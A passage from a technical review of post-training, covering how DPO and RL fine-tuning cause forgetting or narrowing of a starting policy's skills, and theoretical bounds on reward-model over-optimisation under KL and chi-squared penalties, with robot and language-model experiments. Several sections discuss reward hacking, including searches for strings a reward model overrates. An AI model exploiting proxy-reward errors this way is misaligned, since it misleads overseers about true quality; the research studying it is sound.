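A more recent experiment isolates the feedback stage. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained an SFT checkpoint of Qwen3.5-4B with DPO plus an SFT term that keeps the preferred answers likely. All 549 training pairs were about company filings. In 378 of them, a detailed answer of about 200 words was preferred to a shortened version with the numbers and dates removed. In the other 171, a call to the right software tool was preferred to a call to the wrong one.

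Yuan then tested three skills on 160 items each: extracting fields from a passage, writing a tool call, and routing a question to one of five categories by printing the category's label. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and decided in advance to count a skill as preserved only if the 90% intervals for its change lay within 5 points of zero.

| Task | Accuracy before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Change (points) | 90% interval across seeds |
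|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 |

Extraction passed. Tool calls narrowly failed, because a second interval, calculated across test items, reached −5.31. Routing lost between 17 and 45 points depending on the seed. The model often made up labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, instead of choosing one of the five valid labels. Invalid labels peaked at about 20% of answers partway through training and then fell to 11%, so a check on formatting alone would have suggested that the model was recovering. Meanwhile, valid but wrong labels rose to 26%.

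Whether the preference data covered a skill does not fully predict whether that skill suffered. The preference pairs covered neither extraction nor routing, but only routing collapsed. Tool calls got slightly worse even though 171 pairs covered them. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a one-word label is least like the long answers that dominated the data. Routing may also have suffered most because it was the only one of the three skills that the earlier SFT stage had taught and the DPO data left out. SFT had taught routing and tool calls but not the extraction format, and DPO then covered only tool calls. Three tasks are too few to choose between these explanations.

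The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, so likelihood displacement isn't the obvious cause here. At least 96% of the growing gap between preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. But Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term, so we can't tell whether that term limited the damage or contributed to it.

Yuan trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.034% of the model's total, and the model still lost 30 points on routing. These results all come from one small model, with synthetic data and pairs that were easy to tell apart, so the size of the loss may differ in other settings.

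The study also shows that a change in style can easily be mistaken for forgetting. Midway through training, extraction accuracy was 62% when measured by exact match. Most of the apparent errors were harmless differences in wording, such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy rose to 99% when the scoring allowed for them.

### RL forgets less than further imitation

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL erodes old abilities much less than additional supervised training does. They started both methods from the same model and used the same prompts. They trained one group of models with SFT on supplied answers and the other with GRPO on the models' own answers, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

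The team trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Because learning more usually means forgetting more, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved.

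As performance on the new task rose, old abilities stayed nearly unchanged with RL but declined with SFT. The decline was sharpest in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss of old abilities.

The proposed explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and RL tends to find one near its start. Suppose the starting policy answers a question correctly in two ways, A 30% of the time and B 10%, and is wrong the other 60%. RL makes correct answers more likely roughly in proportion to how often they already appear, which leads to 75% A and 25% B. The KL divergence from the start is then $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats. If the SFT data always use B, SFT leads to 100% B, which is also always correct but has a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats, 2.5 times as large.

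Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. The best predictor was the KL divergence averaged over the *starting* policy's outputs, whereas the usual penalty averages over the outputs of the policy being trained. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy task with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights explained only 34–58% in the toy task.

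Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers a model trains on than on the algorithm. In the toy task, the team worked out which correct labels were closest to the starting policy's own outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also tried four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that trained on the model's own current answers caused little forgetting, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses fixed preference pairs, caused more. Training on fixed pairs therefore seems to cause forgetting as SFT does, which fits the loss Yuan found with a combination of the two methods.

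In NetHack, PPO also learned from the policy's own attempts, but it still lost nearly everything. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that RL finds the nearest solution doesn't cover this case. It assumes that training reaches a perfect policy on a fixed set of prompts, whereas the NetHack policy reached no such solution and its own mistakes determined which situations it practised. Their experiments compared RL with more SFT from the same starting point, using rewards that a program could check. They did not test learned reward models or off-policy methods such as SAC, the algorithm that forgot the later stages in the robot task.

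### More reliable on one attempt, less capable over many

A policy can also lose something within the task that it is being rewarded for. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and a harder one in 2%. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is 16%, and with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%, single-attempt accuracy rises to 45%, but the chance of solving the harder problem in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%. Average accuracy barely reflects this loss because the harder problem contributed only one percentage point to it before RL.

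Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained on maths, programming and visual reasoning. In one run they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
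|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on new problems came in the first 150 steps, but most of the drop in the share solved within 256 attempts came later. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.2 points while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 4.4.

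The losses were mostly on hard problems. On the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, another Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 before RL and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's strength. When the team read its successful answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, they found sound reasoning for 24 of them. Sampling the RL-trained model more randomly, to make its output as varied as the base model's, helped only slightly.

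The maths models in this study began as pretrained models without an SFT stage, so they are not strictly imitation policies. The programming and visual models had been through instruction tuning and showed the same pattern. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, by contrast, found no such loss over 32 attempts when RL started from a pretrained model. The number of attempts and the length of training could both contribute to this disagreement. Yue and colleagues also found an exception in their own study, where a model trained with Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms they compared, solved slightly more problems in 256 attempts than the base model did.

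### Can RL also widen what a model solves?

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others became unsolvable, increasingly offsetting these gains. Restricting the updates to the hardest problems, where none of eight attempts succeeded, raised the 256-attempt score above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

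It is less clear whether longer training helps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL first concentrates on answers that already work, which can narrow the range of problems the model can solve, and later explores enough to widen that range. In both the overtraining study and the run by Yue and colleagues, the loss of ability grew as training continued. These findings are compatible if the result depends on whether later training still finds useful new answers, but nobody has established how to predict whether it will.

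Stronger evidence of widening comes from tasks where the starting model never succeeds. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images could not solve mazes needing five or more steps and two or more turns, even with 512 attempts each. After RL, it could handle paths of about six steps and solved roughly 10% of mazes with two turns. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs for a family of puzzles it had never solved. Because there were no full successes to reward, training first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. After the switch, the success rate rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

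Outside help can play the same role as partial credit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, and used SFT to teach it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them. They then ran RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three maths benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points, which suggests that narrowing is real but often small. Because the stronger model supplied the solutions, the gain doesn't show that RL alone can discover them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL without outside exploration mainly changes how often a model gives answers it can already produce.

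Yue and colleagues had suggested that letting a model act over several turns and get responses from its environment might help it find new solutions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. On tasks such as a grid game and multi-turn programming, RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held across three RL algorithms and several model families.

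### Contraction in robot policies

Engineers may want a narrower range of actions when a robot gets only one chance to insert a part. In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) deliberately use RL to narrow the range of actions a cloned policy takes. Their method freezes the clone, which can propose many different actions in each situation, and trains a small network to correct its proposals. A critic then picks the best of several corrected actions. On a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, this raised the success rate from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 attempts.

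Sun and Song measured how varied the policy's actions were before and after RL. The variety fell most where the critic's estimate of future reward rose most, such as just before and during an insertion. It changed less when the arm moved through open space, where precision matters less. The fine-tuned policy also handled random disturbances to its actions better than the clone did, and attempts that began from slightly different positions tended to stay close together. In this case, contraction made the robot more dependable at its task.

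They did not measure the chance of success over many attempts, and they don't claim that RL improved the robot's performance in unfamiliar conditions. Contraction could still do harm if the task later changes, because further RL will rarely discover an action that the policy has almost stopped trying. The loss can also appear when the task stays the same. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tuned a policy with PPO in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions. The fine-tuned policy solved more configurations when given more attempts at each, but still fewer than the pretrained policy, even though it had trained on all of them.

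## How far does staying close to the starting policy protect it?

Penalizing departures from the clone preserved its skill in NetHack and on many of XQCfD's tasks, but an imitation penalty preserved none of the cures in the tumour-dosing simulation. One can calculate how much protection to expect from the KL penalty and what that protection depends on.

### The most the penalised optimum can lose

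The KL-penalised optimum is $\pi_\beta\propto\pi_0\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Taking logarithms shows that $\hat r$ equals $\beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Averaging this over each policy's answers and subtracting gives the exact proxy gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r]=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\beta)\big]$$

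*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the same sum of two divergences to characterise the best achievable reward gain. Neither divergence can be negative, so the proxy gain is at least $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)$.

The true gain is the proxy gain minus the growth of the error $e=\hat r-r$. Suppose that over the starting policy's answers the error is *sub-Gaussian* with scale $s$, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The inequality that limited reward gains in the law for comparisons applies to any such quantity. A policy $K$ nats from $\pi_0$ can therefore raise the average error by at most $s\sqrt{2K}$, and so

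$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\beta K-s\sqrt{2K}\;\ge\;-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

The middle expression is lowest at $K=s^2/(2\beta^2)$, which gives the bound on the right. The penalty therefore limits the harm but does not rule it out. Mroueh derives a related result, in which the proxy's overestimation of the true reward reduces the true gain, and offers it as an explanation for the declines Gao and colleagues measured.

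With $s=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the true reward can fall by at most 1.25 points, and only at a KL of 12.5 nats. If every answer became 1.25 points worse, people would prefer the new answer to the old one about 22% of the time. The bound is somewhat pessimistic. When the rewards are Gaussian, the worst possible proxy is the true reward with its sign reversed, and optimising it lowers the true reward by $s^2/(4\beta)$, which is half the bound.

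Doubling $\beta$ halves the largest possible loss. In the Gaussian case with independent noise, it also halves the true gain, $\sigma^2/\beta$. A stronger penalty therefore makes fine-tuning safer mainly by reducing how much it changes the policy.

The bound holds for any policy whose proxy reward, minus its penalty, is at least the starting policy's proxy reward, even if that policy is not the exact optimum. Engineers can check this condition during training by measuring both quantities on fresh samples. If the penalised score ends up $\delta$ below its starting value, the possible loss grows by $\delta$. When a critic's forecast replaces $\hat r$, its errors change with every update, so there may be no useful value of $s$ to put in the formula.

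### A rare error can make the scale large

Even for a fixed reward model, $s$ can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error. In the earlier example with three answers, where the proxy overrated only the rare answer C, the standard deviation was 0.19. The smallest $s$ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 1.6, because it has to allow for how large the error is when it occurs.

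At $\beta=0.5$, putting 0.19 into the formula would give a maximum loss of 0.04 points, but the true reward fell by 0.95. The correct $s$ gives a limit of 2.6, which is valid but too loose to be reassuring. A sample of 100 answers would probably not have included C, so the estimate of $s$ would have been zero.

### Errors with heavy tails

No finite $s$ exists if large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with *heavy tails*, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. It proves that if the proxy reward has heavy tails under $\pi_0$, then for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that average proxy reward within that limit.

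The construction shifts a small amount of probability to extreme answers and leaves the rest of the policy's behaviour nearly unchanged. Suppose that under the starting policy, an error larger than $t$ occurs with probability $1/t^3$. The new policy gives answers with errors above 10,000 once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a trillion. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.02 nats. If the errors were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2.

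Such a policy does not improve on its starting point, but it is hardly worse. The inequality for the error also applies to the true reward. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ under $\pi_0$, moving the policy $K$ nats from $\pi_0$ can change its average true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in either direction, however bad the proxy, optimiser or critic. For a task that the policy either completes or fails, $\sigma$ is at most ½, so moving 0.02 nats can lower the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

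This second limit protects only policies that stay close to the starting policy. The successful summarisation policy of Stiennon and colleagues had moved 18 nats from its starting point, where the limit is six times $\sigma$. At that distance a policy could in principle lose nearly everything. Kwa and colleagues expect that when the KL budget is fixed and errors have heavy tails, optimisation will tend to lower real quality to make rare exploits more extreme. They argue this from a toy model and have not proved it.

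They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores were approximately Gaussian on 16,000 answers sampled from Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens were also approximately Gaussian, while Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best string they found in 1% of its answers would have a KL of 13 nats, because the string is so improbable, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

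Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the usual reason for over-optimisation, though sampling can't rule out exploits too rare to appear in the sample. An optimiser that learns from its own samples would also be unlikely to find an answer that occurs once in a trillion attempts.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself unbounded and light-tailed, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Since reward models look light-tailed and over-optimisation still happens, they suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still cause over-optimisation. If the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but mediocre ones with a lot of noise, nearly all the highest-scoring answers will be mediocre ones that the proxy happened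 to overrate.

### A penalty based on coverage

A different penalty makes the protection depend on something easier to estimate. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the starting policy covers a policy $\pi$ by

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$C^\pi$ is 1 for the starting policy $\pi_0$. It is 1,000 for a policy that always gives an answer that $\pi_0$ gives once in a thousand attempts, but that policy's KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is only 6.9 nats. $C^\pi$ is, up to a constant, the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies.

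This measure matters because of a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz):

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[|e|]\;\le\;\sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

The only error term on the right-hand side is the mean squared error on the starting policy's own answers, which is close to what reward-model training is designed to reduce. At $\beta=0.5$ in the three-answer example, the KL-penalised policy has a $C^\pi$ of about 138. The inequality then limits its average error to at most 2.23, which is almost exactly its actual error.

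If the penalty is $\beta C^\pi$ instead of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, a similar calculation gives a largest possible loss of $v/(4\beta)$, where $v$ is the ordinary variance of the error over the starting policy's answers. Estimating $v$ still requires a sample big enough to contain an answer like C, but it doesn't require knowing the shape of the tail.

The two penalties differ in how strongly they let a policy favour high-scoring answers. If the proxy reward ranges over $R$ points, the KL penalty allows an answer's probability to grow by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Huang and colleagues show that their penalty allows a factor of only about $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factors are about 22,000 and 11. The table applies each penalty to the three answers, using the $\beta$ that gives the highest true reward for that penalty.

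| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.748 |
| KL penalty, β ≈ 1.7 | 0.570 | 0.424 | 0.007 | 0.768 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β ≈ 0.127 | 0.986 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.959 |

With the KL penalty, C's share rises sharply before the policy has moved much probability from B to A. With the chi-squared penalty, nearly all of B's share moves to A first. The chi-squared penalty is also less sensitive to a badly chosen weight. Lowering the KL weight $\beta$ from 1.7 to about 1 returns the true reward to its starting level, whereas the chi-squared weight can fall to a seventh of its best value before that happens.

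### Guarantees that depend on coverage

Huang and colleagues built this idea into χPO, the loss that barely changed the starting model's win rate in the SquaredPO comparison. It resembles DPO but replaces each log-ratio $\log t$ with $t+\log t$, which penalises both divergences at once. They prove that after training on $n$ comparisons with a suitable $\beta$, the policy falls short of any other policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$. For the starting policy $\pi_0$, $C^\pi=1$, so the trained policy can be worse than $\pi_0$ by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy training could choose, so it can be vacuous even when the data cover the good answers well.

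The theorem is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting the size of the shortfall. Its constant grows as $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. When $R$ is 5 points, this factor is about 22,000, and bringing the possible shortfall below one point would take around half a billion comparisons. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The paper proves that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee for preferences that no single score can describe.

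One experiment compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a fixed baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO wins (%) | DPO wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
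| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the two methods did equally well within the margin of error. Longer training and a smaller $\beta$ did far less damage with χPO than with DPO. This is partly because χPO has a stronger pull toward $\pi_0$, and it stayed much closer to $\pi_0$ than DPO did at the same $\beta$. But keeping DPO's penalty stronger would have produced a policy no better than the best χPO run in the table, and not clearly worse, so χPO improves robustness but not peak quality.

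The theory is less favourable to adding an SFT term to DPO, a common alternative. Huang and colleagues construct a case with a few possible answers in which this combination fails whatever the weights. But an SFT term prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, so this worst case may not resemble ordinary training.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also has coverage as its key condition. It analyses how well a policy trained on $n$ prompts does on new prompts, assuming that the true reward is available and is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. The training prompts must come to cover the features of all possible answers, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The trained policy's penalised reward then falls short of the best possible by order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic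 factors, regardless of the number of features.

Because the best possible penalised reward is at least that of $\pi_0$, this result also limits how far the policy can fall below its start on new prompts. The result assumes the reward model has no errors, so it complements the bound on $s$ but cannot replace it. It also assumes a lot of optimisation. For stochastic gradient ascent, which is closest to practice, the number of steps has to grow as $n^4$, so doubling the number of prompts would require 16 times as many steps. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the predicted $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

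### In practice the penalty can act like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with various penalty weights. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping training early would. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold score.

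Early stopping is still valuable. A run with a well-chosen $\beta$ can settle near the peak of the true reward, whereas an unpenalised run continues past it. But choosing $\beta$ requires the same measurements of true quality as choosing when to stop. In RL, the rule that ties the KL budget to the number of comparisons is too rough to replace those measurements.

The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, which they mostly left at their defaults. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update, which indirectly slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they don't know why.

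KL is an imperfect measure of risk. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a tiny, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

### When the reward leaves out the original task

When the reward omits something that the starting policy already does well, a KL penalty can do more than delay a decline. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned policies for simulated robots to satisfy new human preferences. These were *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a sequence of movements. For each preference, a person compared 1,024 pairs of situations. *FDPP* trained a reward model on those choices, then used PPO with a KL penalty to optimise the policy.

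In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the new preference was to keep its tool out of one corner of the workspace. In the stacking task, one preference was to place the upper block closer to the centre of the lower one, and the other was to turn the blocks to the same angle.

| New preference | Success before | Success after | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: avoid the corner | 98% | 90% | average attempt grew from 58 to 120 steps |
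| Stacking: centre the blocks | 88% | 92% | final offset fell from 3.9 to 0.9 cm |
| Stacking: align the blocks | 88% | 96% | final angle fell from 33° to 21° |

The Push-T reward depended only on the tool's position, with no term for the block. When Chen and colleagues used a small KL weight, success dropped significantly, which they attribute to the policy forgetting the original task. A larger weight kept success closer to its original level, and a very large one left the behaviour almost unchanged. The KL penalty compensated for the missing block term by keeping the policy close to the starting policy, whose actions already reflected how to push the block.

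The effect of the weight on stacking was less regular. A centred or aligned block is also less likely to fall, so optimising the preference helped with the task, and there was less need to keep the policy close to its starting point. The paper does not state how many attempts each success rate is based on, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Part of the drop on Push-T may also come from the preference itself, since the longer route leaves less time before the 200-step limit.

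### Which policy the penalty refers to

Pulling a policy toward its starting point works only if the reference policy stays fixed at that point. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, the reference policies were clones, and they moved because they kept training to imitate the robots' own recent attempts after the original recordings were gone. The clones could propose many different actions in each situation. During practice, either a critic selected among these proposals or a second network learned to produce similar actions that the critic forecast would do better.

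Adjusting the strength of the pull did not help, because the target was wrong. The researchers multiplied the weight of the imitation loss by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the policies collapsed every time. The next table shows success rates on two simulated tasks after a million steps of practice, grouped by when the researchers froze the clone by stopping the imitation loss.

| Cloning stopped after | Arm with two cubes | Four-legged robot with a ball |
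|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Stopping the cloning late still recovered part of the loss. The harm from never stopping varied between tests, and in a separate check in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, all six configurations that kept cloning finished at zero. Filling the memory with 25,000 steps from the starting policy before training prevented the total collapse, but freezing the clone still gave much better results. The pattern also appeared with policies cloned from 300 human demonstrations of lifting and placing objects.

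A frozen clone doesn't help if the policy choosing the actions can move far from it. In one method, a second network chose the actions and was trained to stay near the clone while raising the critic's estimate. Removing the term that kept it near the clone reduced success to zero.

In language models, engineers sometimes move the reference on purpose. They train for a while, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

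$$\pi_k\propto\pi_0\exp(k\hat r/\beta)$$

Five rounds at $\beta=0.5$ therefore have the same optimal policy as a single run at $\beta=0.1$, and the largest possible loss is five times as big as after one round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this argument but reports that it holds only for the proxy. In its experiments, resetting the reference gave about the same reward-model score as lowering $\beta$, but a significantly higher true reward. The researchers look for the reason in the path training takes, which a formula for the optimum doesn't describe.

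*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses both references, giving a share $\alpha$ of the penalty to divergence from $\pi_0$ and the rest to divergence from the current policy. It reports better results than standard PPO. If the reward is held fixed and the update is repeated, the policy converges to one proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\hat r/(\alpha\beta))$. The penalty on divergence from the current policy slows the approach to this limit but doesn't change it. With $\alpha=0$, nothing limits how far the policy can eventually drift from $\pi_0$.

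### Where the penalty applies

In a task with many steps, the usual penalty compares the new policy with the starting one only in situations the new policy reaches. It therefore does not protect skills the new policy has stopped using, such as box-pushing in NetHack.

Small differences per step can also add up to a large change in the outcome. Suppose a robot carries a cup for 200 steps, and at each step one wrong movement would drop it. The starting policy makes that movement 0.01% of the time, and the fine-tuned policy 1% of the time. The divergence is only 0.036 nats per step, yet the chance of dropping the cup rises from 2% to 87%. Over a whole attempt the divergence adds up to about 3 nats, and at that size the limits above permit a complete loss of the skill. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labeled as a per-step average or a total.

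Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and colleagues showing that a penalty on action probabilities can be ineffective for this kind of reason. Laidlaw's group proposes penalising changes in how often the policy visits each situation. In the example, the dropped cups would directly increase this penalty. But according to Kwa and colleagues, heavy tails also make a KL penalty on visits ineffective.

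### How much the start is worth protecting

All these guarantees are relative to $\pi_0$. Staying close to a clone that succeeds 20% of the time protects a success rate of about 20%, and can prevent the policy from reaching a much better one. If the starting policy takes the right action with probability $p$, a policy that always takes it has a KL of $\log(1/p)$ and a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.07 points of reward when $p$ is one half and 0.69 points when $p$ is one in a thousand, so it discourages improvement much more when the good action is rare. This fits the results of XQCfD, whose advantage over less constrained methods was largest when the clone was strong.

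A starting policy with a low success rate can still be a useful reference if it proposes a wide enough range of actions. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, policies trained on noisy or exploratory recordings improved with a frozen clone, because the critic could pick out the better proposals. Clones limited to a single preferred action with random variation around it did not improve. One method used this kind of policy throughout, and its success rate dropped to zero with or without continued imitation loss.

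## What keeps a fine-tuned policy at or above its starting point?

KL and chi-squared penalties limit how much worse a policy can get, but they can't introduce a good action that the imitation policy never takes. Other measures act before fine-tuning, during it, or just before deployment. Many of their published gains are measured against a competing method rather than the starting policy.

### Cloning that keeps rare actions available

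An ordinary clone copies the frequencies in its demonstrations. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the demonstrator goes right 20% of the time. With five demonstrations, there is a 33% chance that all of them go left. The clone then gives "right" a probability of zero, and RL on the clone's own attempts can't correct this because none of those attempts go right.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* proves that this can be fatal. In a constructed task with too few demonstrations, at least half of the possible datasets produce a clone that no amount of practice can bring close to the best policy. The proposed remedy is to average over all the demonstrators who could have produced the data. If every demonstrator is equally plausible beforehand, the average is

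$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of demonstrations that pass through situation $s$, $n(s,a)$ is the number that take action $a$ there, and $A$ is the number of possible actions.

| Demonstrations at the obstacle | Clone's probability of "right" | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| 5, all left | 0% | 14% |
| 500, all left | 0% | 0.2% |
| 500, of which 100 right | 20% | 20.1% |

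The average adds variety only where there is little evidence. The method mixes a small share of it into the clone, and the researchers prove that this causes essentially no loss in expected performance before RL. Adding random actions everywhere works less well because, in the worst case, their share has to shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, or the policy performs worse than the clone.

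A robot's movements are continuous, so counting doesn't work. The researchers train an ensemble of networks, each on a random resample of the demonstrations, to predict the demonstrator's action. They then add noise to the demonstrated actions, with more noise where the networks disagree more, and clone the result. This takes extra supervised training but no extra robot time.

In one set of tests, a simulated robot made 1,000 or 2,000 practice attempts with each policy. A critic trained on the successes and failures then chose among several actions that the unchanged policy proposed. The table gives success rates in percent.

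| Task | Starting policy | Before practice | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | ordinary clone | 71.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 |
| | posterior clone | 69.7 | 74.2 | 81.3 |
| Sort a can | ordinary clone | 43.1 | 70.3 | 76.9 |
| | posterior clone | 44.7 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| 16 kitchen tasks | ordinary clone | 22.2 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| | posterior clone | 23.5 | 55.1 | 63.4 |

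On the lifting task, the ordinary clone scored 12 points below its starting level after 1,000 attempts of fine-tuning. After 2,000 attempts it was 3 points below, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The posterior clone started at about the same level and improved.

Another test on lifting suggests that the benefit comes from better actions to choose from, not from more informative practice. When the critic learned from the ordinary clone's attempts but chose among the posterior clone's actions, success was 82.7%. When it learned from the posterior clone's attempts but chose among the ordinary clone's actions, success was 29.4%, far below the rate of either starting policy. A critic trained on one policy's attempts can evidently choose very badly among another's actions.

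The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone went from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, which could easily be luck, and the posterior clone went from 7 to 13.

### The best imitation score can pick the wrong checkpoint

Language-model teams usually have several SFT checkpoints to choose from, and the one with the highest test score often doesn't give the best policy after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found this when they trained hundreds of models on maths problems for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. In one set of Llama-3-8B models, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

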